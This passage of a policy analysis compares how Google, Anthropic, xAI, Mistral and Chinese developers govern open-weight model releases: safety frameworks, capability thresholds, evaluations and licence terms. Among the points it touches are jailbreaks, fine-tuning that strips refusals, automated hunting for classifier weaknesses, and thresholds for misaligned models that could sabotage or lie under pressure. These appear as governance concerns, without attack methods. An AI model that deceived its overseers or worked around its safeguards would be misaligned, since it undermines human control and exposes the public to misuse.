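A fixed rule would require Google to predict which safeguards will exist, and how well society will be able to defend itself, when a model reaches a critical level. A single ban could also be right for weapons but too strict for hacking. Publishing a model that has barely reached the critical level for hacking would help criminals, but it might also help hospitals and small software projects find flaws in code they can't send to an outside company. They could fix many of these flaws within days, while defending a population against a new disease takes far longer. Google makes a similar distinction when it explains its security levels, pointing to automated defence in hacking and the difficulty of defending against some weapons.

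Google also says openly that benefits affect its decisions. A company with a flat ban would face the same pressure to publish a valuable model, and could rewrite the ban.

However, a commitment restrains a company only if outsiders can tell when the company has broken it. Google judges its own releases by a standard it has not defined, so it could release any model and say it had found that the benefits outweighed the risks. It also doesn't limit the benefits to those for society, and a committee could count winning developers over from Meta or Chinese competitors as a benefit.

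The objection defeats the clause as written, but not the practice of judging each case separately. Google could keep that practice and name the body that decides, test a retrained version of the model, and publish its reasoning before the weights. It could also exclude models that reach the critical levels for AI research, where it recommends the strongest security. Until it makes changes like these, the condition on safeguards is the only real constraint on publishing a dangerous model, and Google can interpret that condition generously too.

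### The first three generations of Gemma

Google was weighing the benefits of open release before it had a framework. In *Gemma* (2024), the report on the first Gemma models, Google's researchers were confident of a "net benefit" but acknowledged that the release was irreversible and that the harms of open models were "not yet well defined".

The next two reports included some tests for catastrophic misuse. Google tested Gemma 2 for hacking, knowledge of weapons, and self-proliferation, meaning the ability to spread and sustain itself without human help. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), the models were much less capable than Gemini 1.5 Pro on these tests. Google tested Gemma 3 with multiple-choice questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the models' knowledge as low.

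These models were well behind the Gemini models of the time. The scores below are percentages on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test that OpenAI also used for gpt-oss.

| Model | Date | Access | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | February 2025 | Hosted | 79.1 | 64.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | Open weights | 67.5 | 42.4 |
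| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | Open weights | 85.2 | 84.3 |

In early 2025, Google could reasonably assume that Gemma was less dangerous than a Gemini model it had already assessed. That assumption is harder to rely on with Gemma 4, which easily beat one of Google's best hosted models from 14 months earlier. Gemma 4 was helped by a "thinking mode" in which it reasons before it answers.

### Gemma 4: the same tests as Gemini?

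Google released the first Gemma 4 models on 2 April 2026, two weeks before version 3.1 of the framework. Google's announcement, *Gemma 4* (2026), highlights their Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use. The Decoder describes the licence as a first for the family. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presented another model in June, when version 3.1 was in force. The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters.

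Google DeepMind writes in its model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, that Gemma 4 undergoes "the same rigorous safety evaluations" as Gemini. But the results it describes concern sexual content, hate speech, harassment, the promotion of suicide and similar problems. The safety section does not mention the framework.

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), published in July, mentions the framework only once, where Google writes that it upholds the framework's commitments. Google cites the 2024 announcement of version 1.0 there, instead of either version that applied when it released the models. The report contains no results for weapons or hacking and does not compare Gemma 4 with any critical or tracked capability level. Google tested the models without external safety filters, which is appropriate because people who download the models can run them without such filters, but it reports no test of a version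 retrained to cause harm.

Google published much more about comparable Gemini releases. It ran its full set of framework tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the model reached the alert threshold for hacking. The model did not reach the critical level for weapons, although it gave accurate technical detail that might lower some barriers for attackers with few resources. In November 2025 Google published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate document on its next major model. Gemma 4 has no published assessment of this kind, although it draws on the research behind Gemini 3, according to Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemma 4*.

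One explanation is that Google does not treat Gemma as a frontier model. Version 3.1 covers models whose general abilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". This probably means Google's best models, since Google DeepMind uses "frontier models" for its "most powerful" ones, although the literal wording would also include Gemma 4, which is far better than Gemma 3. Gemma 4 31B ranked only 43rd in June 2026 on Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Google may run a lighter check on models outside the frontier to see whether they need a full assessment, but it does not report having done so for Gemma 4.

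The exception for open release has therefore probably never determined whether Google released a Gemma model. If Gemma 4 is not a frontier model, the framework hardly applies to it. If it is a frontier model but has reached none of the levels, Google may release it without weighing benefits against risks. Google nevertheless promises in the technical report to share models only when it is confident that the benefits "significantly outweigh" foreseeable risks. That wording is stricter than the framework's rule for far more dangerous models, but Google does not show how it applied the standard to Gemma 4.

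Gemma 4 is quite plausibly below every critical level, but the contrast with gpt-oss is hard to justify. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 85.7 per cent for Gemma 4 31B on GPQA Diamond and 76.2 per cent for gpt-oss-120b, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-120b, the weaker of the two, to be as dangerous as possible and published the results. Stronger open models were available by April 2026, so Gemma 4 may have added little risk, but Google did not publish that argument either.

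*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, reports that an unmodified Gemma 4 model correctly answered 78.9 per cent of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, when guessing would give about 25 per cent. The two other open models in the comparison scored about 83 per cent. The result shows that Gemma 4 has much of the background knowledge an attacker would try to draw out by fine-tuning, but not that it could guide a novice through laboratory work.

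*Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) celebrated the Gemma family's billionth download in August. Google promises in the technical report to monitor how people use the models, but does not explain how it would monitor the use of downloaded copies.

Another limit of the framework is that it may not cover the newest release, CellGemma. *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) describes a version of Gemma 4 that predicts how cells react to drugs, which could be useful in medical research. Google's framework covers only models with "significant generality", which a specialised biology model may lack. Google could instead treat CellGemma as a new version of Gemma 4 and check whether it had gained dangerous abilities, but the framework would require that check only if Gemma 4 itself counted as a frontier model.

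## Anthropic: no rule for open release, and weights treated as something to protect

Anthropic has not published the weights of any of its Claude models, and its current framework has no rule for doing so. The framework mentions weights only as something that other people might steal or alter. A footnote in earlier versions came close to ruling out publication for dangerous models, but Anthropic has since dropped that footnote. Readers now have to infer how the company would treat an open release from rules it wrote for hosted models and weight theft.

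### Four thresholds and the arguments they call for

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December. It contains four thresholds, and for each, Anthropic recommends an argument that any frontier developer should be able to make.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the developer should argue |
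|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replaces the world-leading specialist that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | The same, for well-resourced attackers too |
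| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | The systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress | No outside user will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, even with a leading state's backing, and neither will insiders or the models themselves |

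For weapons and automated research, the developer has to consider the harm people could do through "product surfaces or via theft of model weights". Product surfaces are ways of using the hosted model, such as an app or an API. The developer therefore needs safeguards that users cannot reliably get around and enough security to prevent theft of the weights. For novel weapons and automated research, Anthropic expects the security required to be roughly level 4 on the RAND scale that Google also uses.

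Hacking is missing from the table. In 2025 Anthropic listed it as an ability that needed further investigation, but version 3.4 has no threshold for it. Anthropic can still cover hacking in its Risk Reports, the model assessments it publishes every three to six months.

### What the standard implies for a voluntary release

Anthropic does not apply this standard to open release, so what follows is inference. Read literally, the standard has two parts that a developer could meet by giving a dangerous model away, because a published file is not a product surface and downloading it is not theft.

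Anthropic almost certainly did not mean that, because a downloaded copy is beyond the reach of the company's filters and monitoring, just as a stolen one is. On any sensible reading, the developer must show that having the weights will not make people significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A model at the first threshold can, by definition, significantly help a novice make a weapon, so the developer could show this only if the model's safeguards survived attempts to remove them.

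Anthropic's plan for its own models leads to the same result more directly. At the first threshold, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving what it calls its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs and are at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic may change the details as long as the protections stay equally strong. Someone who downloaded the model could run it without any classifier, so publishing its weights would depart from the plan.

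Version 3.4 does not prevent Anthropic from publishing a model below all four thresholds. The reporting rules are also loose. Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Like Google's rule on new assessments, this one would not apply if Anthropic hosted a model and later published it unchanged. Anthropic would have to report the loss of safeguards, but generally in its next Risk Report, which might come months after the release. However, the company says it should make a strong attempt to keep lasting changes in its safeguards from significantly increasing the risk, which would be a strong reason not to publish a dangerous model.

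The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who implements and interprets the policy, would make the decision. They would have to explain publicly why they thought the benefits justified the risks. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, would normally hear of the decision afterwards, but they would have to approve it if the case relied heavily on marginal risk.

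### The footnote that disappeared

Anthropic used to be more explicit about releasing weights. Version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, set out seven criteria for deploying a model that could help novices make weapons. One required red-teaming to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from the model. In a footnote, Anthropic warned that a model might be unable to pass this test "if weights are released", because fine-tuning would probably make the safeguards easy to remove. It expected the same problem if it let untrusted users fine-tune a model without supervision.

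The footnote remained in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025. It is a prediction about a test, not a ban on open release. But Anthropic promised to restrict deployment of any model that failed the test, so the effect was close to treating open release as deployment without safeguards. The red-teaming requirement was older. In its changelog, Anthropic writes that version 2.0 "still" required intensive red-teaming for general access, which implies that the first version, from 2023, did too.

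Several other rules in version 2.2 also fitted badly with publication:

- Anthropic had to find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in risk.
- If it could not protect a dangerous model adequately, it would withdraw the model or, where the problem was theft, delete the weights.
- If it deployed a model on a partner's computers, it had to document how the model would still meet all the criteria for deployment and security.

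Under the rule on partners, Anthropic's own standards still apply when a model is moved to someone else's computers. The rule does not mention the general public, but it would be strange to require documented safeguards from a cloud company under contract and none from an anonymous downloader.

Anthropic previously required even its least dangerous models to meet a basic standard, ASL-2, which included automated detection of misuse and enough security to stop most opportunistic thieves. Read literally, this standard barred Anthropic from publishing any model's weights. Version 3.4 has no such baseline, so it is more permissive about weak models and less clear about dangerous ones.

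The older tests, at least, would have suited an open release fairly well. Anthropic assumed that somebody might jailbreak the model or steal its weights, so it tested versions without safety training and did at least some basic fine-tuning. It also left a margin in case someone stole or modified the model in the following months and made it more dangerous. This testing was less thorough than OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss, but Anthropic planned it for models it did not intend to publish.

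Anthropic probably removed the footnote when it rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. It had come to see fixed lists of controls as too rigid and replaced them with the broader arguments in the table. The changelog does not mention the footnote, and Anthropic may have removed it only because the test it explained was gone.

### Who ends up with an unguarded model?

Under version 2.2, ASL-3 security no longer had to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that process the weights. This small change matters more for open weights than Anthropic probably intended. Anthropic justified it by saying that it expected a biological catastrophe to come from "large numbers of users having access to unguarded models", and that a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request, was more likely than theft to cause this.

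By this reasoning, publishing the weights would be worse than either a jailbreak or a theft. Anthropic can patch a jailbreak after noticing it, and a thief may keep the stolen copy private. After an open release, one competent person can remove the refusals and post the result for everyone. In the invented example of the 200 would-be attackers, if one of them stole the weights, the other 199 would still face the hosted safeguards, while publication could give all 200 an unguarded model.

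The argument is less convincing as a reason to relax security. Few employees may be able to steal the weights, which makes theft less likely, but one of them could put the file online and give as many people an unguarded model as a deliberate release would.

### Recommendations for the whole industry

Before 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped this promise in version 3.0, arguing that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The arguments in the table belong to the industry-wide part, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

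The recommendations apply to any "frontier developer", including those that publish weights. Meta, for example, would have to make the same argument about Muse Spark Open if the model could significantly help novices make weapons. But the phrase about product surfaces and theft is a poor guide for such a company, because most of its risk comes from people who download the model legally. The recommendations are not binding, but Anthropic hopes that governments or independent auditors will eventually decide which developers have to make these arguments and whether they are good enough.

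An open-weight release by a competitor could also change what Anthropic's own policy requires of it. Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety measures if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a model at the automated-research threshold can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If one of them released the weights of such a model without adequate safeguards, this promise would no longer apply. Anthropic could still be cautious, and it says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but this clause would not require either.

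### How Anthropic releases its models

In practice, Anthropic has consistently treated its weights as something to protect. It first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, and has since put much of its effort into protections that work only while it keeps the weights. Its plans for ASL-3 security included giving staff only temporary access to the weights, with approval from colleagues, and planting fake weights to catch intruders. Researchers were to use tools that didn't give them direct access to the real weights.

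Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes similar work on the deployment side. The company wanted an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It built an automated system, compared it with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers that ran from April to September 2026, and declared the goal met in October. Finding classifier weaknesses more effectively helps a company that can patch the classifier the same day, but it doesn't protect a downloaded model that runs without one.

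Anthropic gave even narrower access to Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it released the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software, because the model was so good at hacking. Version 3.4 has no hacking threshold that would have required this, so Anthropic is sometimes stricter than its written rules. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company went further on 30 November and stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. Anthropic is unlikely to publish the weights of its newest models soon, since it will not currently offer them even as a hosted service.

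### Anthropic's public position on open weights

Anthropic had to explain its views in July 2026, after a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the performance of leading American models. Dozens of companies signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that compares open models with the open-source software behind most of the internet. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort, which urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed, and Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined.

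Critics accused Anthropic of protecting its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, Constantin (2026) saw an inconsistency, because Anthropic had made the same argument as the letter when Washington pulled its model Claude Fable 5 in June.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he thought open models might carry a higher risk of misuse because developers can do little to guard, monitor or withdraw them. He wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

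Amodei rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. This is a good objection to the word "necessarily", but it does not show that attackers would gain more in every field. Amodei accepted this and wrote that testing should settle such questions, including whether developers can make open models safe enough.

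### Is the missing rule a problem?

The public argument in July was about the letter and possible legislation and barely addressed the text of Anthropic's policy, but the same considerations help in judging whether the policy needs a rule for open release.

Amodei's preference for testing over decisions made in advance is a reason to leave out a rule on open release. If researchers find safeguards that survive retraining, a flat ban would soon be out of date. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's commentary, *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, finds Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies. It recommends that regulators consider capability, risk and enforceable controls instead of openness alone. A simpler defence of the omission is that Anthropic wants to keep its policy focused on its most important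 measures, and it has little need for a rule about publishing weights because it doesn't publish any.

On the other side, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that developers permanently lose control of a model's weights once they release them. A developer that relies on testing still needs a rule for which results would prevent an open release, and Amodei's statement does not include one. Developers also change their release plans. OpenAI went years without releasing an open-weight language model before gpt-oss, and Meta closed its main models and opened them again within a year.

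The omission does little harm for Anthropic's own models at present, since its plan to maintain the ASL-3 protections is already an obstacle to publishing a dangerous one. It matters more in Anthropic's recommendations to the industry, because several competitors publish their best models and the recommendations don't cover downloading, which is how most people get those models. Anthropic could fix this by asking developers to consider anyone who obtains the weights, whether by theft or by download, and by restoring the footnote.

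## xAI and Mistral: open releases without detailed release criteria

Like Anthropic, xAI has no rule for open release, but it has published the weights of two Grok models. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and later renamed it, according to Quartz, although its June 2026 framework still uses the name xAI. The French developer Mistral publishes weights more often than xAI and missed the deadline it had accepted in Seoul for publishing a framework.

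### xAI's limits on dangerous answers

xAI (2025) wrote its first framework, a draft dated 20 February 2025, for models it had not yet begun to develop, so the draft covered no existing version of Grok. The *Risk Management Framework* that xAI (2025) issued on 20 August has no such restriction and sets two numerical limits:

- On an internal test that xAI built with SecureBio, the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
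- On MASK, a test that compares a model's neutral answers with those it gives under pressure to lie, it must be dishonest less than half the time.

xAI (2025) kept both limits when it revised the document in December.

Meta, OpenAI and Google first assess what a model can do, then whether its safeguards are good enough. xAI instead limits how the model behaves. A model that can give exact instructions for making a pathogen more infectious can pass xAI's biology test if it almost always refuses to give them. Measuring this is reasonable for a hosted service, but anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the model to stop refusing.

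The biology limit probably also depends on safeguards outside the weights. xAI trains its models to refuse, gives them standing instructions in a system prompt, and runs separate filters that watch conversations for a list of dangerous topics and step in with a short refusal. It sets the limit for "system deployment" and does not specify whether the filters are switched on during the test. Suppose they are, that the model alone would answer 40 per cent of the restricted questions, and that the filters catch nine in ten of those answers:

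0.40 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.04

The hosted system passes with a score of 4 per cent, below the 5 per cent limit. Without filters, the same model scores 40 per cent, even before anyone retrains it. xAI does not describe testing a version retrained to cause harm, so even a score without filters would not account for attackers who retrain the model, whom Meta and OpenAI assume when weights are published.

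The honesty limit is very loose, since a model could lie under pressure 49 per cent of the time and still pass. The limit also has the same problem with downloaded models, because xAI relies partly on a system prompt that tells the model not to deceive, and people who run their own copy write their own prompt.

In 2025, xAI had no numerical limit for hacking and relied only on refusals. It justified this with outside tests in which its models performed below a human professional at long, realistic attacks. Anyone who downloaded a model could remove the refusals, but on that evidence the refusals were not yet preventing much harm.

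AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that safeguards matter a great deal in biology and chemistry, where xAI considers Grok 4 strong. The critique still treats misuse through an API as a fairly small problem, partly because a hosted model only has to avoid giving people more than they can already get from open models. If that is right, publishing a model deserves more scrutiny than hosting one, but xAI's framework gives it less.

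Both 2025 editions also contain an escape clause, in which xAI calls it "conceivable" that the expected benefits of some "type of release" will outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. Publishing weights is a type of release, so xAI could use the clause to publish a model that had failed the biology test. Google's exception for open release is narrower because it waives only the security of the weights. However, xAI's own example is much more cautious. xAI describes giving a model with dangerous hacking abilities to trusted parties because defenders would gain more than attackers, which is nearly the opposite of letting the public download it.

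### Looser criteria in the June 2026 edition

In the edition that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) dropped its numerical limits and the clause about benefits. It now promises to go ahead with a model only if it finds the "systemic risks" (a term from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers) acceptable. It refers to risk tiers and safety margins but doesn't define them. The new rule is stricter on paper because benefits no longer excuse a bad result, but it is harder to check than a limit of 1 in 20, which outsiders could at least have tried to test models against.

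xAI does not mention open weights in this edition. The nearest it comes is a promise to choose safeguards "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". A careful reviewer could get a good rule out of those words by giving no credit for filters, monitoring or account bans when the strategy is to publish. Another reviewer could observe that the model is old and approve the release.

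Some of xAI's monitoring would work for a downloaded model. It may search software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of misuse, and it accepts reports from people who have modified its models. But the emergency measures it lists for a serious problem are revoking user accounts and temporarily shutting the system down, and neither affects a copy on somebody else's computer.

The reassessment rules could also allow xAI to publish an old model's weights without a new assessment. xAI runs a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year and may run smaller evaluations in between, for example when it releases an updated model. Publishing an existing model unchanged is not a listed trigger for reassessment. A material change in the reasons for considering the risk acceptable is a trigger, but xAI would have to decide that publishing the weights counts as one.

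### Two Grok releases and a late third

| Model | Hosted launch | Weights published | Licence | Safety results with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | 17 March 2024, after four and a half months | Apache 2.0 | None in the announcement |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | August 2025, after about a year | xAI's own | None on the download page |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Promised for about February 2026 | Not known | Not known |

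xAI published Grok-1 before it had a framework and two months before the promises in Seoul. xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) describes a model with 314 billion parameters in the raw state in which it came out of its first phase of training, with no fine-tuning for conversation. Such a model has presumably had no refusal training either, so there was nothing for an attacker to remove.

The second release is a better test because it came a few days after xAI finished its August 2025 framework. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* reports that Musk called the model Grok 2.5 and described it as "our best model last year". The download page, xAI's *Grok 2*, uses the older name. It explains how to download about 500 gigabytes of files and run them on eight large graphics chips, and it links to the licence. It does not report how many restricted biology questions the model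 answers, with or without filters. The European Open Source AI Index, which records what developers disclose about their models, likewise found only usage information in the model card, and no paper or training code. These omissions did not break the framework, in which xAI wrote only that it "may" publish benchmark results. But nobody outside the company can tell whether xAI applied its new limit to the first model it published under the framework.

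The November 2025 version of xAI's licence leaves much of the safety work to users, making each one responsible for "appropriate safety measures, including filters and human oversight" (xAI, 2025). This is sensible for a company building a product, but it won't stop someone who wants help with a weapon, because that person can leave the filters out. xAI can also revoke the licence, and the user must then delete every copy. This is the closest thing to a recall in any of these releases, but it works only if the user complies.

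Some of the terms protect xAI's business more clearly than they protect the public. Users may not train other general-purpose models on Grok 2 or its outputs, although a later clause says the agreement places no restrictions on outputs. Deccan Chronicle quotes an engineer who complained of "anti-competitive terms".

Few people seem to have wanted Grok 2. Its download page at one point showed 7,813 downloads in a month, compared with more than three million for gpt-oss-120b. The model's size and age have probably limited misuse more than its licence has.

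When he released Grok 2, Musk promised the weights of Grok 3 in about six months. He confirmed the plan in February 2026, when the six months were up, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). By early December the weights had apparently still not appeared. Publishing them would be a more serious step than either earlier release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists Grok 3 among the models trained with enough computing power to fall into the EU's systemic-risk category.

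xAI has given very little argument for publishing weights. The Grok-1 announcement describes the model and the licence and offers no reasons. Jiang, in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, presents the second release as part of a contest over who supplies the world's free models. In its 2025 frameworks xAI does make a case for openness of another kind: because Grok answers people publicly on the social network X, anyone can see and criticise its behaviour, and xAI can respond quickly. That is a fair point in favour of a public hosted model. It doesn't carry over to published weights, since xAI cannot correct the copies.

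xAI's more recent "open source" releases have been ordinary software. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, describes how xAI published the code of its programming tool Grok Build in July, a day after users discovered that the tool was uploading whole folders of their private files. Programmers can read such code to see what it does to their computers. Weights are far harder to inspect, so publishing them gives much less of this reassurance.

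### What waiting controls

According to TechBriefly, xAI opens a model once its successor is stable. If xAI did this consistently, the delay would amount to an unwritten release criterion, but there is little evidence that it does. xAI published Grok-1's weights twelve days before announcing Grok-1.5, while Grok-1 was still its current generation. Only one release fits the pattern, and another promised release is late. Musk hasn't presented the delay as a safety measure, and companies have an obvious commercial reason to keep a model closed while they can still sell it.

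Delay can still make a release safer, whatever the motive. During a year of hosted use, the developer learns what people try to do with a model and which jailbreaks work. Software companies get time to fix flaws that the model could find. Most importantly, other developers may publish something better in the meantime. By August 2025, xAI had replaced Grok 2 with Grok 3 and then Grok 4, and OpenAI had just released gpt-oss. An attacker had little reason to choose Grok 2, so publishing it probably added very little risk.

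But the model itself is just as dangerous after the wait. In the invented example of the 200 would-be attackers, publishing the weights a year later still leads to 16 successful attacks a year, unless most of the attackers could by then get the same help elsewhere. Delay therefore reduces risk mainly through what other people do in the meantime, and xAI controls almost none of that. It would fail in the case that matters most, where an old model is still more dangerous than anything available for download.

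The length of the delay also depends on what counts as a successor. xAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Grok 4.7 on 21 September. A policy of publishing each model's weights once a newer model replaces it would have made Grok 4.5's weights public after five weeks. If the UK AI Security Institute is right that open models trail leading ones by four to seven months in hacking, a leading model would probably be behind the best open models after a year but could still be well ahead of them after five weeks.

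A year of hosting a model without incident is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because filters and account bans may have stopped the attempts that would have shown how dangerous the model was. xAI could make its habit of hosting models before releasing them into a useful rule by committing to a minimum wait in months, and then publishing the weights only if a maliciously fine-tuned version adds little dangerous capability beyond the open models available at the time. The second condition would provide most of the protection, but it requires a test that xAI has not described.

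### Mistral

Developers agreed in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the February 2025 summit in Paris, and Mistral missed that deadline. In March 2025, METR (2025) listed twelve developers that had published a framework, including xAI for its draft but not Mistral.

Mistral signed the EU's code of practice later in 2025. The code's safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks throughout a model's life, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. Signing commits Mistral to a process, but it doesn't show the public what test result would lead the company to withhold a model's weights.

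Mistral's releases in 2025 do not suggest an unwritten rule against publishing dangerous models. In May it launched Mistral Medium 3 without public weights. In June it published the weights of a small reasoning model, Magistral Small, but offered the stronger Magistral Medium only to customers. In December it published the weights of Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, under the Apache licence on launch day. That release broke the apparent pattern of withholding more capable models and showed that size did not rule out publication. Mistral most likely kept the other models closed for commercial reasons, since it needs products to sell.

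Mistral has long argued that open models offer an alternative to an oligopoly of AI companies, and that customers who run a model themselves keep control of their data. Both are good reasons to want open models in general, particularly for European governments and firms that would otherwise depend on American suppliers, but neither helps decide whether a particular model is too dangerous to publish.

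The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, Mistral and China's DeepSeek. Mistral came last, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. The institute is the non-profit behind a 2023 open letter, which Musk signed, calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Its reviewers grade AI companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The grades cover each company's safety work as a whole, so they don't separately measure how it handles published weights. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the same edition, after replacing its framework with a fuller one, but it was also keeping its main models closed at the time.

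## Chinese developers: frontier open weights with few company-level rules

Most of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 have come from China, and other developers, including OpenAI with gpt-oss, compare their releases with them. The main publishers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), MiniMax, and Zhipu (GLM), which calls itself Z.ai outside China.

None of the five appears to have published its own frontier safety framework. METR's December 2025 list of twelve companies with a framework includes none of them, although Z.ai promised in Seoul to publish one by February 2025. Outsiders therefore have no company rule to check a release against.

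### What the five companies publish

Four of the five developers have generally published the weights of their best models. Moonshot called Kimi K3 its most capable model when it released the weights in July 2026, and Z.ai published its flagship, GLM-5.3, in August. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. MiniMax published the weights of its main model, M2, in October 2025.

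Alibaba is the exception. It has published the weights of many Qwen models but offered some of the largest, such as Qwen3-Max in September 2025, only as hosted services. Alibaba has a large cloud business, so its reasons are probably commercial.

The developers have usually reported little about dangerous abilities. Z.ai gave no results for hacking or safeguards when it published GLM-5.2 in June 2026, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 open day") lists highlights from the company's technical report. They cover the model's design, its training, and tests of reasoning and coding, but include no tests for weapons or hacking.

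DeepSeek was more candid about its earlier model R1. In a September 2025 Nature paper, it rated the model's own safety as moderate and said external risk controls improved it. It also warned that people could fine-tune a public model in ways that weaken its protections. DeepSeek had published the weights eight months earlier, and it did not adopt a rule for later models in response to this risk.

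### Three collective documents

The Chinese document closest to a Western framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote it with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety. The framework uses "red lines" for intolerable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings. Developers may routinely deploy a model that is below the yellow line. A model between the two lines needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

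The assessor assigns a model to a zone based on where the developer deploys it, who might misuse it and what it can do. The same model could therefore be in the green zone as a hosted service and in the yellow zone as a download. Read literally, "controlled deployment" also rules out publishing a yellow-zone model. But DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax have not adopted the framework as their own policy. Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the framework in 2025 and could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry, and several of those models were already free to download.

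The industry's own promises are broader and weaker. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by a national industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their practices. The commitments set no capability thresholds or conditions for publishing weights, so a company that found a model dangerous in testing could still publish its weights and keep every promise.

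China's national cybersecurity standards committee released version 2.0 of the government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The framework warns that flaws in an open model spread to the products people build on it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. However, it is guidance, and it does not specify how dangerous a model has to be before a developer should withhold the weights.

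### Two safety decisions without a written rule

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access in controlled environments in the meantime. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying an open release.

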